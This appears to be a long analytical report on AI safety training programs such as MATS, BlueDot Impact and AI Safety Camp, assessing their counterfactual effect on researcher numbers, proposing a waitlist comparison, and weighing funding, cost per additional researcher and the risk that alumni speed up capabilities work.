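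Only six people, or 2%, named MATS. Seven named MLAB or REMIX, an interpretability bootcamp, and five named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals. But the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when these programs were new. MATS and MLAB took a few dozen people per round, whereas university groups had reached far more. The published table doesn't show how many respondents had attended each program, so it can't be used to compare the programs' effects per participant.

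Coefficient Giving chose respondents informally, partly through organizations that recruit people into the field. It also warned that respondents may have had the programs it funds in mind because it ran the survey. The survey missed most people who had joined a university group and then chosen an unrelated career. A group that kept 1% of its members in the field could therefore look as influential as one that kept 10%, if it had ten times as many members.

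Another problem is that several programs can each claim full credit for the same researcher. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety team, met Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats, did MATS at Redwood and then stayed there. Kaufman thought that the student group and the conversation with Shlegeris had each probably made the difference, and that interning at Redwood, through MATS or otherwise, had been necessary. All of this could be true, because missing any one step might have kept him from ending up at Redwood. But if the Harvard group, the retreat and MATS each claimed one extra researcher, Kaufman would be counted three times.

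Programs can also bring forward a career that would have happened anyway. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. That led to the ERA and GovAI fellowships. Starting six months earlier is useful in a fast-moving field, but the benefit is much smaller than that of adding a whole career.

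### The missing comparison

A program's counterfactual effect depends on how many participants would have entered the field without it. The follow-ups measure only how many did enter, and missing replies and loose definitions make even that uncertain. Suppose 80% of fellows enter the field. That figure would be the same whether the program added five people per 100 fellows, because 75% would have entered anyway, or 50, because only 30% would have.

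Nobody can observe what would have happened without the program. Participants can guess, as they did for BlueDot and MATS, but they may not know which other opportunities they would have found.

The usual solution is to track the careers of similar people who didn't take part. They have to be applicants who nearly got in, since most rejected applicants differ from fellows in the abilities and interests that lead to a research career.

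### Evidence from other fields

Economists have made such comparisons for training programs in other fields. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compares people who applied to the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000 and whose scores were just good enough for a grant with those who just missed out. A grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

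This method works only if the funder follows the scores. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) found that about one decision in eight went against the scores, because NIH staff also considered their institute's priorities. A comparison at the cutoff can mislead if staff pick an applicant with a worse score for a reason that also affects the person's later career.

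Heggeness and colleagues instead matched funded applicants with unfunded ones who had similar scores and, in some versions, similar backgrounds. Among everyone who applied between 1996 and 2008, 19.2% of those funded and 8.8% of those not funded later won a major grant for independent research, a gap of 10.4 percentage points. Excluding some applicants, mainly the weakest, reduced the gap to 8.2 points, and matching reduced it to between 2.6 and 4.6 points. The fellowship still seems to have helped, but much of the original gap came from existing differences between funded and unfunded applicants.

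An NIH research training program for young doctors is a closer parallel to MATS because it took people with little research experience. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) follows 3,075 men who interviewed for the program between 1965 and 1975. The program counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War it attracted many doctors who would not otherwise have considered research.

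Of those who attended, 69% went into a research job after their training, compared with 46% of those who did not attend. Adjusting for differences such as earlier publications and medical school narrowed the gap from 23 points to about 17, and a similar gap remained at the end of their careers. The interviewers may have noticed promise that the records don't show, so some of the remaining gap could be a selection effect. The training lasted two to three years at one of the world's best research centers, so 12 weeks at MATS is unlikely to change people as much.

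Choosing participants at random avoids most of these problems. *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) evaluated two programs in Poland that had more applicants than places. One paired women with experienced technology professionals who helped them look for work. The other cost about $15 per person and helped women build a portfolio to show employers. Athey and Palikot found that, a year later, mentoring had raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points and the portfolio program had raised it by 11.

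Each program benefited different women. Assigning people with an algorithm that predicted who would benefit worked 11% better than letting experts choose whom to mentor. MATS mentors may also struggle to pick the applicants who would benefit most, because the one they most want to work with may already be on the way to a research job, while a less polished one might gain more.

The Polish results may not apply directly to AI safety, which has far fewer jobs. Kairos and Constellation heard that dozens of qualified people may compete for one research post, so a program could greatly improve its participants' chances of getting a job and still add few researchers to the field.

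*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) provides some evidence on founder programs. It studied Start-Up Chile, which gave new companies money and a shared workspace, and gave some of them entrepreneurship training too. Money and workspace combined with training significantly improved the companies' performance, but the study found no evidence that money and workspace alone did. AI safety nonprofits have different goals from Chilean startups, but this result is a reason not to assume that money and workspace are enough for their founders.

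These studies make it plausible that a good fellowship changes some careers. We can't use them to estimate how many careers MATS changes, but they suggest how misleading a simple comparison can be. In the two NIH studies that adjusted for differences between applicants, those differences explained about a quarter to three-quarters of the original gap. Applicant differences could easily matter as much at MATS, which is more selective than the NIH fellowship was.

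### Comparing MATS fellows with its waitlist

MATS could use its existing records to compare the 63 applicants on its summer 2026 waitlist with the 63 people who had the lowest-ranked offers. This would be a much better test than an alumni survey.

The two groups should be fairly similar, because application scores do little to distinguish applicants who get this far. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite score and results on a take-home test that 87 people completed. But mentors also had results from interviews and work tests, so some differences probably remain. MATS could adjust for earlier publications, which it found consistently predict later ones.

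Suppose that 70% of the people with offers and 50% of those on the waitlist enter the field. The gap is 20 points, and its standard error, which shows how far chance alone would typically move it, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 63 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 63) = 0.085, or 8.5 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. That would be good evidence of some effect, but the effect could be small or very large. If the true gap were only 10 points, a single round would have about a one in five chance of giving a statistically significant result. Combining six rounds of this size would raise that chance to about four in five. MATS now runs three rounds a year, so it could collect enough applicants in about two years if the other rounds were as large.

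Each stream ranks its own applicants, so MATS should compare people just above and below the admission cutoff within the same stream. It would also need to keep the original rankings, because applicants admitted from the waitlist after someone declines would otherwise end up in the wrong group. As at the NIH, it should check how often offers departed from the rankings.

The comparison should keep everyone in their original group, even if they turned down an offer or got in from the waitlist. If 57 of the 63 people with offers attend and six of the 63 on the waitlist get in later, the groups' attendance rates differ by 81 percentage points instead of 100. If an offer affects people's careers only by letting them attend, a 20-point gap in outcomes then implies an effect of 20 / 0.81, or about 25 points, for those who attended because of their offer.

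Waitlisted applicants who join other programs would be a harder problem. If any good fellowship raised a person's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, and 40% of waitlisted applicants went to Astra, LASR or somewhere similar, the gap between MATS participants and waitlisted applicants would shrink to 12 points. That would still be a fair estimate of what a MATS place adds when other fellowships exist, but it would understate the effect of fellowships in general. MATS should therefore record every program that people in both groups join.

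Waitlisted applicants can also reapply to MATS. About 26% of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS, and waitlisted people probably have a better chance than most of getting in. If many of them get in a few months later, comparing them with participants would mainly measure the effect of a delay.

Competition for jobs could make the effect look too big. If a fellow and a waitlisted applicant both apply for a vacancy at a safety organization and the fellow gets it, the gap between the groups grows, but the field has no more researchers than if the other applicant had been hired. Asking employers whether they would have filled the post without the fellow would help, though they would often have to guess.

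MATS should define AI safety work before it looks at anyone's career, and count paid jobs separately from unpaid independent research. Whoever classifies the careers should not know which group each person was in. They should also search equally hard for information about both groups, since MATS is likely to be in closer touch with its own alumni. The first useful results would come in late 2027 at the earliest, because many of the summer 2026 fellows will be on extensions until then.

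The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff. It would help in deciding whether MATS should add or cut places, but it wouldn't show how much the program helps its strongest fellows, who might have succeeded anyway or might gain the most from a good mentor.

A lottery for the last few places in each stream would remove most of the doubt about whether the groups were alike. Other training programs have done this. *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (2021) describes a course in Buenos Aires and Bogotá that offered places to a random subset of applicants, and the World Bank used random selection to evaluate a bootcamp in Medellín. Mentors may dislike leaving part of the choice to chance, but they would lose little, because they have already said they would be happy to work with everyone on their list.

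## Funding and cost per additional researcher

Most participants pay little or nothing, so nearly all the money comes from donors. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the foundation's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmakers. Its biggest grantees include MATS, Constellation, BlueDot Impact and LISA. The team also funds conferences, career advice and journalism, so only part of the $150 million went to training.

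### Who else pays

Other donors give much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted about $34 million for all AI safety work in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Schmidt Sciences was one of several funders that together committed over $30 million to the research organization FAR.AI that year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

A small donor can still make a difference by funding a group before larger donors do. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a program that gives experienced people a budget to make grants and has spent $5.2 million in total. In 2023, $143,000 of that provided the initial funding for Timaeus, a research group founded by MATS alumni. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which is the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far.

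Companies mostly pay for their own fellowships. Governments have put more money into research than into training. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners have raised £27 million for alignment research, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants like these help trained people find work.

Relying on one foundation also affects programs it doesn't fund. When AI Safety Camp was raising money in early 2025, it had received $30,000 in smaller grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund but no main grant. This was partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear thinking and AI risk, and other groups had then turned to the same few donors.

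A dominant funder also influences which programs people start. Bergal lists projects her team would like to see, such as retreats for university students and Bay Area programs for mid-career professionals. She tells founders not to follow such lists too closely, but founders who need a grant have good reason to follow them. The foundation has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

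### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which could change who pays for training. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the company's staff have joined a program for donating their shares, and that the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. TechCrunch estimated the staff's pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, at a share price of $95. If 1% of the staff's pledges went to training programs, that would be $230 million, well above what Coefficient Giving's team gave in 2025.

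Much of the charitable money hoped for from Anthropic's IPO will take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Some shares are in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to charities. The company's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, but they can change their minds. Donors may also prefer to fund global health, animal welfare or political campaigns rather than AI safety.

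More donors would make programs less dependent on one foundation, unless the new donors let that foundation choose what to fund. Coefficient Giving already does this for some donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than its main backers, across all its causes.

Anthropic money also creates a conflict of interest. METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. A training program has less need for a rule this strict, but its fellows may later judge Anthropic's safety claims. Donors who work at Anthropic may also prefer mentors who share their views. Programs that expect these gifts should disclose their funders and keep donors out of mentor selection.

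### What one place costs

The table gives the cost per participant for four programs.

| Program | Cost per participant | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 | £440 | The alignment course |
| BlueDot Impact, 2024 | £550 | Its forecast for that year |
| AI Safety Camp, 12th edition | About $970 | Basic budget of $126,000, assuming 130 participants |
| MATS, 2026 | $40,800 | Each additional fellow |
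| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | About $140,000 | Four months' pay and compute only |

ARENA pays no stipend but covers five weeks of housing and meals, so it probably costs more per person than the camp and less than MATS.

Kidd gave the MATS figure of $40,800 per fellow in November 2025, when he was raising money for larger cohorts, an autumn round and the Residency. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, which leaves $13,800 of that figure for everything else, such as housing, meals and staff. For winter 2027, the stipend and the lower of the two compute limits total $43,200, so a fellow who uses the full compute allowance will cost more than $40,800 before housing.

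AI Safety Camp is cheap partly because its organizers accept low pay. In its appeal for the 2026 edition, the camp said that $40,000 in donations, plus money left over from earlier camps, would pay two organizers $30,500 each and support 25 projects. Stipends would raise the cost considerably. With $300,000, the camp could have paid its usual stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 per person to more than 150 people across 40 projects.

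### From cost per place to cost per researcher

A cheap program can be poor value if its participants would have entered the field anyway. The relevant figure is:

cost per additional researcher = total cost / number who entered because of the program

BlueDot Impact made 342 offers for its 2022 course, which cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total. Two years later, 105 more of these people were working on AI safety than at the start, and BlueDot thought that about 20 of them would not have entered the field without the course. The table shows how the cost per additional researcher changes with the number who entered because of the course.

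| Who entered because of the course | People | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 105 | £1,400 |
| The 20, plus a quarter of the other 85 | 41 | £3,700 |
| Only the 20 | 20 | £7,500 |
| Half of the 20 | 10 | £15,000 |

The estimated cost per additional researcher varies tenfold, but even £15,000 is much less than a year's salary, so a donor could reasonably fund this course without knowing which row is right. The formula also excludes the benefit of helping people start sooner. If the other 85 each started six months earlier because of the course, it added more than 42 years of work that the last two rows don't count.

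For MATS, the cost per additional researcher depends much more on how many researchers the program is assumed to add. If it adds 50 for every 100 fellows, each additional researcher costs about $82,000. If it adds five, each costs $816,000. For comparison, *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work, split between career changes and independent research.

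MATS fellows also do research during the program. Spending $40,800 over 12 weeks is equivalent to about $177,000 a year, which is within the range of salaries at the MATS Residency. If the research is worth that much, it justifies the spending even if the program has no effect on fellows' careers. Introductory courses don't produce research, so only what participants do afterwards can justify their cost.

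These are also average costs, while a donor needs to know what an additional donation would achieve. *When you donate can matter more than where* argues that the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an additional one now. A good record alone therefore doesn't show that a program needs more money.

### The Arb Research assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to estimate how many researchers the camp had produced. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton led the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment on the assessment before it was published in 2024. Yagudin co-wrote the assessment, which names Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

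Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction.

Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If the camp was pivotal for none of the participants who didn't reply, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%.

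Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures and estimated that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. That works out to $6,000 to $60,000 per additional researcher, and Arb used $12,000 to $30,000 as its main range. At the survey's lowest rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

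The main estimate is based on only eight people, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb also counted publications on AI in general, so some of the eight may not have become safety researchers. Arb acknowledged that applicants to the camp are already interested in the subject and might have started publishing without it. However, the method misses people who went into policy or engineering and never published.

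One reader thought the camps had differed too much in format and leadership to assess together. Arb agreed that the early, in-person camps were different, which was partly why it had focused on the three online ones. A former participant said the camp's main benefit had been encouragement to attempt research at all, and guessed that this worked far better in person.

Kidd objected to judging programs mainly by how many new people they bring in. MATS tries to speed up the progress of people who are already on their way to becoming researchers, because training a researcher takes a long time and depends on scarce mentors. He thought that without MATS, a junior researcher would often get a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. Holton agreed that the two programs complement each other, so their costs per researcher aren't directly comparable.

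Holton first estimated a cost of $3,000 per year of work, assuming that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and do ten years of research. A reader called this much too optimistic. Holton then discounted each later year by a further 20% and counted only half of the new people as scientists, which raised the cost to about $13,000 per year of work. Allowing three years before they start would double that.

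Arb estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 to support an existing researcher for a year, and tentatively concluded that training a new one was slightly better value. But if the same donor also has to pay the new researcher's salary, funding people who are already trained may be better value.

### Costs that budgets leave out

Mentors often have jobs elsewhere, so their employers bear much of the cost of their time. A mentor who spends two hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks gives up 24 hours, worth about $2,400 to $3,600 at the $200,000 to $300,000 base salaries that Arb Research reports for some company researchers. At that rate, mentoring a cohort of 120 fellows would take nearly a year and a half of one senior researcher's working time.

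Mentoring may still be a good use of a mentor's time. Each hour of mentoring would go with 20 hours of work by a fellow, so it is worthwhile if an hour of the fellow's work is worth more than three minutes of the mentor's. But if the fellow produces nothing useful, the mentor has lost time that donations can't replace.

Participants also give up pay. An engineer earning $200,000 a year would forgo about $46,000 in salary during a 12-week fellowship and receive $19,200 from MATS, plus housing and meals. AI Safety Camp participants who work ten hours a week for three months contribute about 130 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $2,600 per person, almost three times what the camp spends per participant.

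Some people also leave useful work behind to enter the field. A reader of Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their background, and asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless, or with experience in public health, should switch. Another reader knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Such a switch can succeed, but a full account would still subtract the good they would have done in medicine.

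Rejected applicants also spend time applying. MATS turned down or waitlisted 2,077 people in summer 2026. If each spent five hours on their application, they spent more than 10,000 hours in total, or 82 hours for every offer MATS made.

An entrant may need several programs. If someone took BlueDot's course and then MATS, the field spent both the £440 and the $40,800 on them, but BlueDot's calculation includes only the £440.

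### Will new researchers have time to repay the cost?

All these calculations assume that new researchers will have years of useful work ahead of them. One reader of Bergal's post expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and guessed that about half of new entrants will never catch up with it at research. That reader would already put less effort into programs for beginners.

One reply was that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that they do more by helping others understand the risks or by building tools that help countries and companies cooperate. The first reader agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but thought newcomers who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

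One reader accepted, for now, the argument that newcomers can make up for inexperience by using AI. But a newcomer who mainly manages AI agents needs to know enough about safety to direct them well, or another agent could soon do that job instead.

Bergal answered that people often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. She thought short timelines were a serious objection mainly to programs for much younger people, such as high school students. Her experience as a funder is relevant, but she is more likely to hear about people who progressed quickly than about those who stalled.

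How long additional researchers do useful work matters more when a program is expensive. Suppose each does only two years. At £7,500 per additional researcher, BlueDot's course would cost £3,750 per year of work, or £7,500 if half of them never contribute. If MATS adds 20 researchers per 100 fellows, each costs $204,000, or $102,000 per year of work, excluding salary. At that price, a donor might do better to hire people who are already trained, if enough are available.

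Short AI timelines favor programs whose participants do valuable work during training, and experienced recruits, who need less time to become useful. A cheap course can still be worth funding, but more of its value would have to come from people who move into research quickly or who go into policy, communications or management.

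## Alumni in capabilities work and the net effect

Programs that train AI safety researchers could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. They teach people to train and modify language models, skills that the companies building those models need. ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply to both safety and general AI development. Fellowships also give newcomers months of contact with researchers at frontier labs, and a lab that hires a fellow gets a capable engineer whose training donors funded.

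The lab may get a better reputation too. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of AI Safety Camp, feared that labs would use their alignment research to look responsible, which could help them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Ellen also objected to 80,000 Hours listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on a board of positions picked for people who want to do good. Some of the jobs, such as IT support, had little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours removed one of them but kept listing similar ones.

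If this criticism is right, a program could place most of its alumni in safety jobs and still do harm.

### How many alumni do capabilities work

Estimates of the number of alumni in capabilities work differ widely.

| Source | People counted | Share in capabilities work | Safety workers per capabilities worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey published in 2024 | 72 alumni | 1.4% | 35, leaving out independent researchers |
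| Clay's LinkedIn data | 647 current and former fellows of nine programs | 4.5%, counting everyone at a frontier lab outside its safety teams | About 18 |
| MATS career data cited in 2026 | Not given | About 10%, if 80% work on safety | 8 |

The 1.4% in the MATS survey represents one person. MATS originally listed five alumni in capabilities work, then removed two who had not finished the program in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three replied too late for MATS to include them in its statistics.

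Two of these three alumni worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on startups meant to boost AI safety at Entrepreneur First's def/acc incubator, which doesn't sound much like capabilities work. Counting all three would lower the ratio from 35:1 to about 12:1, although MATS would also have to add any late respondents who worked on safety.

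Clay gave the 4.5% figure, or about 30 people, in reply to a reader who asked how many fellows worked for frontier labs and in which roles. It excludes people explicitly on safety teams, but could still include labs' policy staff and safety researchers whose profiles don't name their team. It also leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company. Several of the nine programs also train people for policy work, and those people are less likely than MATS fellows to get a job building models.

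The 8 to 1 ratio comes from a comment on Asya Bergal's 2026 post, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The commenter refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate that Ryan Kidd of MATS published in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), so the commenter is almost certainly Kidd. He describes the data as longitudinal but does not define either kind of job.

The MATS survey probably gave a lower figure partly because alumni on a pretraining team had less reason to answer questions from a safety organization. It also covered only the first four programs, and labs have hired many more people since. The 8 to 1 ratio deserves the most weight, because Kidd had good reason to prefer a more flattering number. A later MATS survey, in 2025, asked alumni what type of organization employed them, but it doesn't settle the matter because its results have no separate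 category for capabilities work.

### Why job titles settle little

Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop to make models behave as people want. It also turned programs that continued a piece of text into useful assistants, and interest in AI surged.

Kidd compared capabilities work to a plane's engine and safety work to its steering. In his analogy, people wanted the plane to fly faster once they could rely on it to land in the right place. He was unsure whether this technique had sped up AI unnecessarily, and thought someone else would soon have developed it anyway.

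Someone on a safety team may therefore help a company sell its product or release a more powerful one sooner. A participant in the discussion of Bergal's post took this argument further. If companies always release models slightly more powerful than their safety methods can handle, better methods just lead them to release more powerful models. Research that works on today's models but would fail on much more capable ones might then do more harm than good. The participant no longer believed the most extreme version but knew people who did.

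A job title can also make someone's work look worse than it is. A person on a pretraining team might spend their time keeping dangerous material out of the training data. A safety researcher can also move to a product team without changing employer. People move from product to safety work too, and Kidd counted alumni who returned to industry as successes if they gained skills that could later get them hired for alignment work.

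### The basic calculation

The overall effect depends on how many people a program adds to each kind of work and how much each of them matters:

net effect = (added safety workers × good each does) − (added capabilities workers × harm each does)

If we accept the 8 to 1 ratio and assume the program led all of these alumni to their current work, its net effect is negative only if one capabilities worker does more harm than eight safety workers do good.

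Kidd thinks the harm is much smaller than that. In 2023 he estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation", and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. The 2026 comment suggests that one new safety researcher could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though it adds that ten would also be a reasonable figure. Even if one safety worker offsets only five capabilities workers, the harm cancels 2.5% of the good when eight alumni work on safety for every one in capabilities.

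Kidd's argument relies on neglectedness, the idea that an extra person does more for a small field than for a large one. Another reader illustrated this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 people to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven.

That test is too easy to pass. A program that sent 900 people into capabilities work and 100 into safety would also improve the ratio, from 10 to about 9.9.

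A more useful measure is how much safety research gets done before dangerous AI arrives. If dangerous AI is five years away and 5% more capabilities researchers make progress 5% faster, it would arrive about three months sooner. Without MATS, 1,000 safety researchers would do 5,000 years of work before then. With MATS, 1,500 researchers would have about 4.8 years each and do roughly 7,100 years of work, about 40% more, even though half the alumni went into capabilities work.

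In this model, each additional capabilities worker cancels about a tenth of a safety worker's contribution, in line with the more optimistic end of Kidd's 2023 estimate. A program with eight alumni in safety work for every one in capabilities work would do net harm only if its capabilities alumni sped up AI about 80 times as much as the typical capabilities researcher.

The model probably exaggerates how much extra staff speed up AI, since progress also depends on computing power. But it leaves out other things people could do with the lost three months, such as passing laws. Kidd's estimate is for a typical capabilities researcher, but people doing pretraining at Anthropic could easily do more harm than someone working on image generation, because they are helping to build some of the world's most capable models.

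If each capabilities worker instead does as much harm as a safety worker does good, the total at 8 to 1 is still positive, but it depends much more on how we classify people. If 44% of those counted as safety workers were really doing capabilities work, the good and harm would cancel out.

### Compared with having no program

So far, the calculation has credited the program with everything its alumni do, including work they would have done anyway. In every row of the next table, 80 of a program's 100 alumni work on safety, 10 work on capabilities and 10 do something else. The rows differ only in what these people would have done without the program.

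| Without the program | Added safety workers | Added capabilities workers | The total is negative if one capabilities worker does more harm than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in safety or capabilities | 80 | 10 | 8 safety workers do good |
| 50 in safety, 30 in capabilities | 30 | −20 | Never negative |
| 70 in safety, 5 in capabilities | 10 | 5 | 2 safety workers do good |
| 75 in safety, 2 in capabilities | 5 | 8 | 0.6 safety workers do good |

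The same 8 to 1 ratio can therefore come from a program that takes people out of capabilities work or from one that mostly puts them into it. Even the program in the last row has a positive total on Kidd's estimates, but someone who thinks a capabilities worker does as much harm as a safety worker does good would want to close it.

Kidd's 2023 post suggests that MATS is closer to the second row. The typical fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so he thought most would have worked in AI regardless. That is plausible, but many AI jobs don't involve frontier models. A physicist who would otherwise have forecast sales for a supermarket could speed up AI much more if a fellowship leads to a job at a frontier lab.

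Some people would otherwise not have worked in AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes an account by Neel Nanda, who expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Partly because of a call with 80,000 Hours, Nanda spent a year doing AI safety internships, then worked on interpretability at Anthropic and is now at Google DeepMind. If the call and the internships made the difference, they added a safety researcher. But if Nanda had moved to a product team, the call and the internships would have added a capabilities worker, since the alternative was finance.

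The net effect also depends on whom the employer would have hired instead. If Anthropic would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer for its pretraining team, an alumnus who takes the job does little additional harm. A program likewise deserves less credit when an alumnus takes a safety job that another qualified applicant would have filled. Frontier labs pay well and have plenty of applicants, so they can probably fill most capabilities jobs without help from safety programs.

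*AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. Frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year. Slowing the growth of safety programs may therefore do little to slow those companies.

### Did field-building help create the labs?

Averages can miss the effect of a few unusually influential people. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, efforts to get people working on extinction risks led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought that if those companies count, such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far.

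Oliver Habryka, who had assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, had made a similar point earlier. In a passage Ellen quoted, he wrote that ideas and people from AI alignment, effective altruism and the rationalist community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three labs. He wrote that he would have felt better about a world without those labs, though he was quite uncertain.

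Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI disasters. She doubted that the labs had sped up AI enough to greatly shorten the time to prepare, and thought that without them people would have been less aware of the risks. She also expected any future effect to be much smaller, because AI now attracts huge amounts of money and talent from elsewhere.

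Habryka agreed that both benefits and harms should count. He thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the net effect so far was strongly negative. In the movement's favor, he cited its long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and the number of people who now draw on its ideas when deciding what to do.

The founding of the labs is weak evidence about whether today's courses and fellowships do harm, since all three companies are older than MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact. But it shows how much a few founders can matter. The founder of a frontier lab could easily speed up AI 80 times as much as a typical capabilities researcher. Programs for founders should take this possibility seriously, because a company founded with a safety goal can end up competing to build the most powerful models.

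Neither side can test its view of what would have happened without the movement. Bergal's job is to fund field-building, so she isn't a neutral judge. She acknowledges, though, that field-building can do harm in ways the formula leaves out, such as misrepresenting important ideas to the public or giving power to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as one of the movement's substantial negatives. She advises skeptics to judge each program separately.

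### Where programs lead people

Habryka also thinks some programs are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. When a reader asked how to tell them apart, he suggested looking at the incentives participants face afterwards. A program is more likely to do harm if it mostly leads people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves. It is more likely to do good if it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand accurately what is happening. He did not think such a short test could classify every program.

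Looking at incentives avoids some of the problems with job titles. By Habryka's test, a safety job at a frontier lab would be doubtful because the employer profits from more capable models, while a job at an independent evaluator would probably look better. But the test is hard to apply to a program like MATS as a whole, because its fellows may work with an OpenAI team or with a researcher designing an international agreement. Judging each stream separately would be more informative, and fairer to Anthropic's fellowship, which now has separate tracks for safety and capabilities work.

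There are good arguments for having safety-minded people inside labs. One commenter replying to Ellen pointed out that employees can learn what a lab is doing and use that knowledge later, even if they can't change anything at the time. Capabilities researchers may also take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who does. If a lab behaves recklessly, employees can blow the whistle or leave a written record of their concerns.

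Ellen agreed that whistleblowing could make these jobs worthwhile but doubted that many people would do it. Ellen also expected competition to make labs less cautious over time. OpenAI's closure of three safety teams since 2024 supports that prediction, although safety staff may have influenced decisions that outsiders never heard about.

Kidd also argued for working on safety at a lab on other grounds. If a company can sell a safer model that performs almost as well as the best one, its competitors lose their excuse for not doing the same, and governments can require them to. This gives safety researchers a reason to help make the safer model competitive, which a critic would call capabilities work.

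How much a researcher gains from joining a lab also depends on the topic. Kidd said people can do excellent interpretability research on models somewhat behind the frontier, since these are as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier. Research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one benefits more from access to the latest models. A fellow who wants to do interpretability research can therefore join an independent group without giving up much.

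### What programs do about it

Most programs try to keep their alumni out of capabilities work through admissions. ARENA selects people who seem likely to work on safety and advertises mainly through safety channels, its own mailing list and the 80,000 Hours job board. At the end of its eighth round, 25 of the 26 participants had safety jobs lined up, were applying for them or planned to apply. The remaining participant planned to work on AI safety and biosecurity. None reported plans to do capabilities work, but they may have been reluctant to report such plans to organizers who had just given them five weeks of free training, and a good offer from a lab could change their minds.

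MATS relied on similar filters in 2023. According to Kidd, it advertised mainly by word of mouth and on safety forums, job boards and Slack groups. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety and know about as much as someone who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship so that people who mainly wanted money or a career in AI would go elsewhere.

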